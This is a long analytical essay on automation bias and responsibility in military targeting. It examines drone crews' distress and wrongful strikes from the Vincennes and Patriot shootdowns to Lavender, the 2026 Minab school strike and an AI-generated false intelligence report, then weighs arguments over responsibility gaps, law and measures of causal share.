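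The evidence on how being unable to prevent harm affects drone crews is mainly testimony. A sensor operator known as Simmo told Lee about returning from a trip and, 18 hours later, being back at work watching captors behead a prisoner, "powerless to do anything about it". Blair and House, a former Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, argue that watching someone you care about suffer is very different from suffering yourself. Crews watching over soldiers on the ground may well experience this, but neither source can show how much of the distress comes from powerlessness and how much from the sight itself.

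### Would more autonomy relieve crews or harm them?

Some people expect autonomous weapons to reduce crews' distress, since a person who didn't choose the target might feel less guilt about the death. The association between felt responsibility and PTSD symptoms gives this some support, as do the laboratory studies in which people felt less responsible when a machine shared the work. But the crews reported shared responsibility, which people can feel without having fired, so a supervisor who switched the weapon on or could have stopped it might feel it too.

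Others expect autonomy to harm crews by making them watch deaths they can't prevent. Simmo's testimony and the findings on witnessing are consistent with this, but neither compares people who could have intervened with people who saw the same thing and could not. They suggest that seeing civilians die is harmful, but don't show whether lack of control makes it worse.

Army operators provide a weak test of the second prediction. They mostly watch, yet they had fewer PTSD diagnoses than other soldiers. This counts against the view that watching without control is usually very damaging, although the records don't show which operators saw people die or what they could have done about it.

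The two predictions also leave out a supervisor on the loop, who can stop the weapon. If it kills a family while she hesitates, she can't tell herself that she was powerless, and failing to prevent a wrong is a recognised source of moral injury. She might feel worse than a pilot who fired after studying the target for weeks and was sure of it. If she has only a few seconds to veto each attack, she could feel guilty for failing to stop one even though she had very little chance to do so.

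Autonomy would also change how much people see. A supervisor might never watch a target with his children, which could make the target's death easier to bear. But if she supervised many weapons, she might see more deaths in a shift. If each death distressed her half as much as it would a Reaper pilot, but she saw four times as many, her total distress would be twice as great, assuming that distress adds up.

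The war in Ukraine has produced many more drone operators, and their work can be far more physical than supervision. Veteran Hub (2026), a Ukrainian organisation that studies veterans' return to civilian life, quotes a 39-year-old former operator on flying: "It felt as though you no longer had legs, but wings." If software took over the end of such a flight, an operator might feel less like the killer, or might feel trapped in an aircraft he could no longer control. Many Ukrainian operators also work within range of enemy fire, so it would be hard to tell how much of any later distress came from their work on screen.

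Congress has ordered the US military to study the mental health of its drone personnel. According to Task & Purpose, the study will also cover people who analyse footage or work in targeting, and will examine the effects of witnessing lethal strikes remotely, including civilian deaths. The study could test both predictions if researchers recorded, for each death a person saw, whether that person had made the decision to attack, could have stopped the attack or could only watch. Researchers would also need to compare people who had seen similar things and worked similar hours.

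## Accident investigations and wartime records

The drone crews in those surveys mostly knew whom they were attacking and did so deliberately. Official inquiries and wartime reporting cover attacks that went wrong, sometimes in enough detail to show what was on the screen and how much time people had to read it.

A wrongful attack in which people used a machine is not in itself evidence of automation bias. To show bias, an inquiry would have to establish that the machine's output was wrong or incomplete, that people had contrary evidence they could have used in the time available, and that they relied on the machine instead. It would also have to establish that no rule required them to act as they did. Few records establish all of this.

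### A wrong symbol accepted

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery began to track it. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

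According to a summary of the board of inquiry that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its designers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

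The missing reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria and the crew were partly repeating its test. Their best remaining check was to wait. The board thought the Tornado's flight path would soon have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. If the target had been a real missile, however, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

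The crew most needed to know how rarely such a symbol would be right. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in its 2005 report on Patriot that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 batteries, giving the radars millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such chances and the software went wrong once in a million, it would still produce two false missiles. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every symbol for one would be false, even though the software was almost never wrong about aircraft.

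The crew certainly made a commission error. Automation bias is a plausible cause, but the published findings don't show it. The crew made the obvious check, had little other information, and had been taught by their own army to trust the machine. The board's findings are much stronger evidence of bad criteria and bad training than of a flaw in how the crew weighed what they saw.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode. If this account is right, the shooting is one of the few publicly known cases of a weapon with a human on the loop killing someone by mistake. The people in charge seem to have misunderstood what the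 machine would do next, which is different from seeing a wrong target and letting the attack proceed.

### Accurate data misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation and had access to the ship's recordings.

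The recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily in its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. But early in the flight, one of the ship's crew had picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport, where it received the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, people in the control room treated the airliner as an F-14. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

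Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first considering the aircraft a possible threat and deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. One officer said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him. Small displays showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to read the number, wait and read it again to find out.

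Fogarty concluded that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had worked as designed. He suggested that a crew member under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which was called "scenario fulfillment" in the investigation. *The Vincennes Incident* (1995), by Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway, offers a less psychological explanation. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. When Rogers asked about the old number, someone may have given him accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

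The Vincennes is a poor example of misleading automated recommendations, though Mary Cummings uses it as one. Aegis did not recommend an attack, and a crew that relied more on its altitude data would probably have held fire. The misplaced military code is the closest thing to a commission error, since the crew accepted it without establishing which aircraft it came from. But the case doesn't show automation bias under either explanation of the reported descent. It does show that telling crews to be more sceptical of their machines can be the wrong lesson. Scepticism might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to look more carefully at the screen to avoid shooting down flight 655.

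Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who was right to disbelieve a machine. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second sensor that did not share the first one's error, and he knew what a genuine attack should look like. His job was also to report the warning, while others would have decided whether to retaliate. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a human in the loop. His case is weak evidence about what most officers would have done.

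### Lavender and the rules for approving targets

The Patriot crew had one object to judge, but in Gaza, according to the first reports, an Israeli system called Lavender supplied thousands of names. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army then attacked many of them at home. One officer, who felt he had "zero added-value as a human", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

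The officers also told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output by hand, found it about 90% accurate and then approved its general use. If that figure held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them had little or no connection to a militant group. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

The Israeli military disputes the most important parts of this account. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

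Later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin in the Washington Post, in December 2024, supports parts of both accounts. She described a process in which an analyst vetted the machine's recommendations and a senior officer added those that passed to a bank of targets. But her sources said that Lavender gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to be militants. They said that analysts had once needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to corroborate a prediction, that the army cut this to one when the war began, and that some poorly trained soldiers did not corroborate predictions at all. The military told her that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

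If these reports are right, much of the deference came from rules. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate, lowers the score a person needs to be marked, or allows 20 seconds for a check has decided how much error to tolerate before an analyst reviews any target. An analyst who then approves a wrong target in 20 seconds may be following orders. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, his error isn't automation bias if the time limit made it impractical to find the contrary evidence.

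The commander's decision isn't necessarily automation bias either. He may know the error rate and consider the deaths acceptable, which could be a terrible moral judgement without involving any mistake about the machine. He would show automation bias if he believed Lavender was more accurate than the sample showed, or if he assumed that the sample's error rate would still hold after he lowered the threshold for marking people.

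Commanders could test whether the rules or automation bias led analysts to miss errors by changing the rules. They could give analysts ten minutes for each name and tell them to look for reasons to reject it. If the analysts then caught many more errors, the original time limit and instructions had caused most of the problem. If they still approved nearly everything despite having evidence against some of the names, that would point to automation bias. No published record contains such a comparison.

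One of Abraham's sources showed some sign of trusting the machine itself. He preferred a statistical mechanism to a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and said the machine's coldness "made it easier". The Patriot findings include no such direct testimony about an operator's attitude. His testimony doesn't show that he ignored contrary evidence, and grief might well have made an unaided soldier's judgement worse. According to Keating's summary of +972's reporting, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp". They could have done so out of either bias or obedience, so automation bias in Gaza is plausible, but most accounts simply assume it.

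### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

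The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. In mid-October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, although others involved said it had been nearly complete for months. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Most of the public detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Several newspapers carried or summarised what they said, so those articles add little independent confirmation.

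Three things went wrong, or may have, and only one directly involves AI. The first was outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the base, and a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database.

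This kind of mistake also happens without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for that of a Yugoslav military supply agency and its databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand but that his doubts had not stopped the strike.

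At Minab, planners used AI in choosing targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders find, rank and assign targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, during the war. Planners entered the school's site, which was still classified as a military facility, into Maven, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven therefore did not discover the school or classify it as military by itself. According to the officials' account in the Los Angeles Times, staff had needed hours to prepare such target lists in earlier conflicts, and much of that work now took several minutes.

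Human review was the last chance to find the mistake. Officials said the demand for an overwhelming first strike, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours, had left less time to finalise targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team had looked at the site. Target vetting, an additional but optional check, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried it out, although a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

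In their main charge of over-reliance, the officials say some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind each target, which suggests that Maven had previously done little or none of this.

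If so, the people who waited for a warning were reassured by its absence, which gave them no information about the risk. Suppose 5% of 1,000 targets have out-of-date entries. If the software flagged 80% of those and raised no false alarms, ten out-of-date entries would remain among the 960 unflagged targets, a risk of about 1% for each. If the software doesn't look for out-of-date entries, all 50 remain and the risk is still 5%. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the software flags 80% of them will estimate the risk at about a fifth of its true level.

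This would be an omission error, perhaps the clearest in the wartime records, but it hasn't yet been shown to be a case of automation bias. The officials have not said publicly who held the mistaken belief, whether those people were responsible for checking this site, or whether they would have looked at recent images if they had known what Maven did. A reviewer using the same old database without AI might also have approved the strike. People with direct knowledge of the investigation allege something close to automation bias at Minab, so it is more than an assumption, but it remains only plausible until the report is public.

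The latest public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission that reported in September 2026. It found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the site was a military target, as the law requires, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the findings are not binding. They concern the attackers' failure to verify the target, which can happen whether or not a force trusts a machine too much.

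Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Even if this is true of Minab, it does not address the officials' complaint that people made the decision after relying on software for a check it was not doing.

On 16 September 2026, critics of military AI testified in Washington before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describes the hearing as an examination of accountability, civilian protection and rights. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses claimed human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The invited witnesses presented arguments, not findings about Minab or any other strike.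 The claim that targeting may move too fast for humans to authenticate is consistent with what the officials described, but testing it would require records of how long reviewers spent on each target.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN published an account of a mistake that people caught in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

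According to summaries of CNN's story, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about information on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

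Officials caught the error shortly before the operation, when they examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it. The published accounts don't name these officials, give their positions or explain what made them look again. Keating writes that CNN did not establish how the error came to light. CNN also couldn't determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the military command that supplied the manifest information responded to CNN's questions.

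Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. The suspicion is reasonable, because the analyst seems to have passed on a conclusion without checking it properly. But nobody has said publicly what the analyst could have checked, or how much time there was. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relates that one of CNN's sources said such a tool had invented something in intelligence work before, and that several thought young analysts especially likely to trust the tools without enough question. These are colleagues' impressions and don't rest on a comparison of error rates.

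The description fits the officers who received the report much less well, because they apparently didn't know that a machine had produced the conclusion. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the report had the standard format that decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The officers were trusting an institution and its analysts, as they would have done 20 years ago. People can hardly compare their reliance on a machine with its accuracy if they don't know it was involved.

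The effect could still be worse than ordinary automation bias. The officer at the radar screen knows that the symbol comes from software and can ask how often the software is wrong. Once the chatbot's conclusion became a standard report, readers could no longer see that it came from software, and each could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked the evidence. If five people approve a report because they all trust the analyst, their approval adds nothing to the analyst's own check, and in this case the analyst may not have made one.

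### What the records leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes mistakes look easier to avoid. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of medical cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care as appropriate was about 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An inquiry into 290 deaths is likely to be at least as vulnerable to this effect.

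Anyone can now find the football pitch at Minab in the 2018 image, because they know which of more than 1,000 sites to look at. The reviewers did not know this, but that does not fully excuse them. At ten minutes a site, checking recent images of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one long day for 17 people. The American military could have spared that time, even if nobody knew beforehand which site the check would save.

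The organisations that hold the evidence also have an interest in what it shows. The Ministry of Defence published only a summary on the Tornado, and the American military investigated its own ship, the Vincennes. On Gaza, anonymous officers' accounts conflict with official denials, and there are no logs from Lavender that could settle the matter. Sometimes there may be no adequate record. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If an armed force can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't work out whether its people defer to AI too much.

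Even complete files on every disaster would leave out the mistakes that supervisors caught. Suppose one army's software proposes 100 wrongful attacks in a year and its officers stop 90 of them. Another army's software proposes ten and its officers stop none. Each army has ten disasters to investigate, and the files could look identical, even though the first army's officers are far better supervisors. The Petrov and Chinese ship cases are on record because the stakes were extraordinary and someone eventually disclosed them. When an officer correctly rejects a doubtful symbol on an ordinary night, nobody has a reason to open an inquiry.

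## Who is responsible: arguments, law and studies of blame

The Patriot crew fired the missile that destroyed the Tornado, but other people had written the software's criteria, taught the crew to trust the system and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Many people might therefore bear some responsibility for the two deaths, though it may be hard to divide it among them. Some philosophers argue that a more autonomous weapon could kill wrongfully and leave nobody who deserves the blame.

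### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, for harm done by machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers and users can't predict. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that correctly identifies soldiers who have laid down their arms and deliberately bombs them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers.

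Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out the reasoning behind such cases roughly as follows:

1. A self-learning autonomous system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some situations, nobody can justly hold its programmer, user or owner morally responsible either.
3. Such a system can therefore cause harm for which nobody can justly hold anyone responsible.

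Sparrow argues that a machine can't be held responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer. The claim about humans relies on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. For example, a driver who has her car checked regularly is not to blame if a wheel comes off. Sparrow thinks blaming a commander for an autonomous weapon's choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that nobody should develop or use such weapons.

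Oimann (2023) sorts the debate by whether philosophers think responsibility gaps exist, whether they consider them a new moral problem, and whether they think that problem can be solved. Few would blame the machine, so they mainly dispute whether some human always deserves the blame.

Sparrow's example of an aircraft that chooses to commit a crime nobody expected is the strongest case for a responsibility gap. Errors like those in the wartime records are easier to foresee. If a commander knows his software wrongly marks one person in ten, he can predict that wrongful attacks will follow, although he can't say who will die in them. He has much more control over those deaths than a parent has over what a grown child does.

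### Accepting the risk, sharing it or signing for it

One reply to Sparrow is that a commander accepts the risk when he uses the weapon. He chooses where it operates, for how long and against what kind of object, even though he doesn't choose each target. An artillery officer who shells a town doesn't choose which buildings his shells hit, but we would still blame him if one hit a school. This reply is convincing if the commander had a fair idea of how the weapon would behave. If the manufacturer hid bad test results from him, the reply fails, but the manufacturer is then to blame, so there is still no gap in responsibility.

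Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. A developer may have tested the software badly, a trainer may have taught officers to trust it too much, and a commander may have ignored complaints. Each is to blame for a particular failing, even if that failing alone would not have killed anyone. This reply doesn't help if everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong person. But in that case perhaps nobody did wrong, as with some accidents involving ordinary weapons. Sparrow would have to show that such deaths are worse, or harder to accept, when a machine chose the victims.

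A third reply is to make someone answerable in advance. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", in which an armed force may use an autonomous weapon only if someone first accepts responsibility for whatever it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) examines this proposal.

A signature would ensure that somebody has to respond when the weapon goes wrong, but it would not make that person guilty. Kneer and Christen summarise a distinction by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci between culpability, which means deserving blame or legal liability, and accountability, which means owing others an explanation. A general can promise to explain an unforeseeable failure, and perhaps to resign over it, but promising to accept blame doesn't make him deserve it. The proposal also depends on superiors to enforce the promise,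 and they may have approved the weapon themselves. They might excuse the general, or have a junior officer sign instead.

### Commanding a machine

Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who did not commit a crime himself is still liable if he had actual control over the subordinates who did, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Oimann considers whether the doctrine could cover autonomous weapons in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*.

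The philosopher Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino, who co-wrote the study of Belgian cadets, test that idea against psychology in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2025). They give three reasons to think that people could accept a machine as a subordinate. First, people readily treat machines as if they were human, and American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and promotions. Second, observers hold commanders responsible for what robots do. Third, working with a machine does not seem to reduce people's sense of agency in morally difficult tasks.

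The third reason is the weakest because it depends on intentional binding, which has given opposite results in similar experiments. As evidence for a responsibility gap, Oimann and Salatino cite the finding that both giving and carrying out orders weaken people's sense of agency. They suggest the gap may be real if neither commander nor subordinate feels like the author of an act.

They nevertheless conclude that such findings should not rule the doctrine out, since armed forces already hold commanders responsible for human subordinates despite this weaker sense of agency. That seems right, because a drunk driver may feel no responsibility for a crash and still be fully responsible for it. How responsible a commander feels matters more for whether he takes care beforehand than for whether he is guilty.

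### Feeling less responsible and taking the blame

Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the way an interface can let operators feel less accountable for what they do through it. An officer sees a symbol, a score and a button, and the software appears to have made the decision. Coco adds that relying on a machine's assessment may strengthen a person's impression that she acted reasonably and legitimately.

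The same officer may afterwards become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it, and so protects the system and its builders.

An officer can feel too little responsibility for a strike, which is the buffer, and still be given too much of it by others, which is the crumple zone. Suppose she approves 40 targets in a shift and feels that the software chose them all. One turns out to be a family's house. Investigators find her name in the log, attribute the deaths to "human error" and blame her, without ever examining the software.

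The two effects could also strengthen each other. If commanders expect the operator to take the blame, they have less reason to fix the software or hire more reviewers. If the software then does more of the work, the operator may feel even less responsible for the next approval.

There is better evidence for the moral buffer than for the moral crumple zone. People fairly consistently report feeling less responsible when a machine shares their work, though they don't necessarily make worse decisions. Inquiries vary in whether they unfairly blame the nearest human. The British board that examined the Tornado shootdown, for example, found serious faults in the software's criteria and the crew's training, so it did not place all the blame on the operators.

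### Whether automation bias excuses an operator in law

The Tornado was a military aircraft on the crew's own side. Coco asks what would follow if a Patriot crew had shot down a civilian aircraft instead. His analysis suggests that a poorly trained operator who approved the attack within a minute, because the software had marked the aircraft as a missile, would probably not be guilty of a war crime, and that her automation bias would help her defence.

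The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. To convict the operator of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that she meant civilians to be the target. She lacked that intent because she thought she was shooting at a missile. An honest mistake of this kind is a defence even if it is unreasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. She would not have this defence if she had recognised a civilian aircraft and chosen not to correct the machine's error.

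The same statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Coco thinks automation bias would usually protect the operator here too, because the court's rules require the operator to have personally judged the harm excessive. The legal scholar Tim McFarland suggests reading "knowledge" broadly enough to include wilful blindness, where a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. Coco notes that the court has not adopted this reading, and that the operator might still lack intent.

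Some courts have used a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means seeing that a result is possible and accepting that it may happen. On that standard, an operator who suspected that the symbol was wrong and fired anyway could be guilty, but one who trusted the software too much to doubt it would probably not be.

A person can be negligent about a risk she never noticed. In English law, she is negligent if she takes an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in her situation. Coco thinks a negligence offence could cover operators whose automation bias led them to miss an error.

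It would probably still not apply to the poorly trained operator who had one minute to decide, because a reasonable person in her situation would have had the same time and training. The table compares her with two other operators who approve the same wrong target. It extends Coco's analysis using Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias.

| What the crime requires | One minute, poor training, no useful check available | Enough time to check, but she did not (weak bias) | She saw contrary evidence and still followed the software (strong bias) |
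|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty if she honestly believed the software |
| Recklessness | Not guilty, unless she foresaw an error | Probably not guilty, unless she realised that she was taking a risk | Possibly guilty, if the evidence had made her doubt |
| Negligence | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

Where liability requires more than negligence, the law can favour operators who check less. An operator who opens the side window, feels uneasy and fires anyway may have been reckless, while one who never opens it can honestly say she had no doubts. This result is troubling if the law is meant to encourage operators to check.

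Even negligence may be hard to prove if most people make the same mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and co-authors in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although their instrument readings contradicted it. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same error. A defence lawyer could argue that an error most trained pilots make is not a gross deviation from reasonable care. The prosecutor could reply that a reasonable person is not necessarily an average one, and that a whole profession can be careless.

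Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind, perhaps with lighter sentences. Strict liability would convict an operator who had only one minute to check as readily as one who never bothered to check. It would close the gap in the law by making the person nearest the machine take the blame for the whole system's failures. Negligence seems fairer, especially if it also applies to those who trained the operator and set the time limit.

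Prosecuting the commander instead is not simple. On the usual view, command responsibility requires human subordinates, so he can't be liable for a weapon's "crimes". Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a crime can mean a forbidden act, whoever or whatever commits it, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law. The operators are the commander's human subordinates, and he may have failed to control them properly. But if their automation bias means that they lacked the necessary intent, they may have committed no crime for which he could be held responsible.

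### Measuring a person's causal share

Courts and inquiries may want to know how much the human contributed to a system's decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure based on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. When a machine classifies a target and a person decides whether to attack, the person's causal responsibility is

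Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the outcome before we know the classification, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The officer's share is 0 if we can predict her action exactly from the machine's output, and 1 if the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

Suppose she approves and refuses equally often, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Whether the machine reports "target" or "not a target", she follows it 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

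H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

Her causal share is therefore about 0.29. If she followed the machine 99% of the time, it would be about 0.08, and at 80% it would be about 0.72.

Douer and Meyer also calculate the share for an ideally rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and has some information of her own. They score the person and the machine on how well each can tell targets from other objects. With equal preferences, her share drops below 20% if the machine's score is more than double hers, and is close to zero if it is more than three times hers. Even an officer with no automation bias may therefore contribute almost nothing if the machine is much better than she is. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because having a role doesn't guarantee her any influence on the outcome.

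In Douer and Meyer's model, being in the loop or on the loop makes no difference, because the human always makes a choice and carries it out. Real supervisors can freeze or run out of time, and then the outcome depends on the default. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), presents its own application of the measure as a proof of concept.

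The result also depends on which decisions we count. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects and marks 100 as targets. The officer approves 99 of those and never sees the other 900. If we count all 1,000 objects, her share is about 0.02. If we count only the 100 she saw, her share is 1, because the machine's output was "target" every time and so can't help us predict which one she refused. An army could choose the second calculation to show that its officers were in control, and an officer's defence lawyer could choose the first to show that her share was small.

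### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

A causal share of 0.29 does not mean that an officer is 29% to blame for a wrongful death. Two officers might each follow the machine 95% of the time. One checks every reading carefully and refuses only when the evidence is bad. The other never looks and refuses one recommendation in 20 at random. Their causal shares are the same, but the second officer is far more to blame. A third officer who ignored the machine and decided by tossing a coin would have a causal share of 1.

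The measure also averages over many decisions, while people are usually blamed for a single one. Douer and Meyer mention an alternative that looks at a particular event. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before her own choice would have made a difference. If the weapon could not fire without the officer's approval, N is 0 and her responsibility for that attack is 1. If a colleague had also approved it and either approval was enough, N is 1 and her responsibility is one half. These numbers still leave out what she knew, how much time she had and what her duties were.

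Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility. They point out that the law may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome she barely influenced, and that wrongly telling her she caused a death may lead her to blame herself. An inquiry could use their measure of causal responsibility to show that an operator's role was nominal, but not to determine whether she performed that role carelessly.

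### Whom observers blame

Sparrow expected people to "baulk" at holding a robot morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested this with his scenario, in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in half the versions and an autonomous AI in the other half. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), who rated how responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

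Participants blamed the human pilot more than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they also blamed the AI. Their average rating of its moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan.

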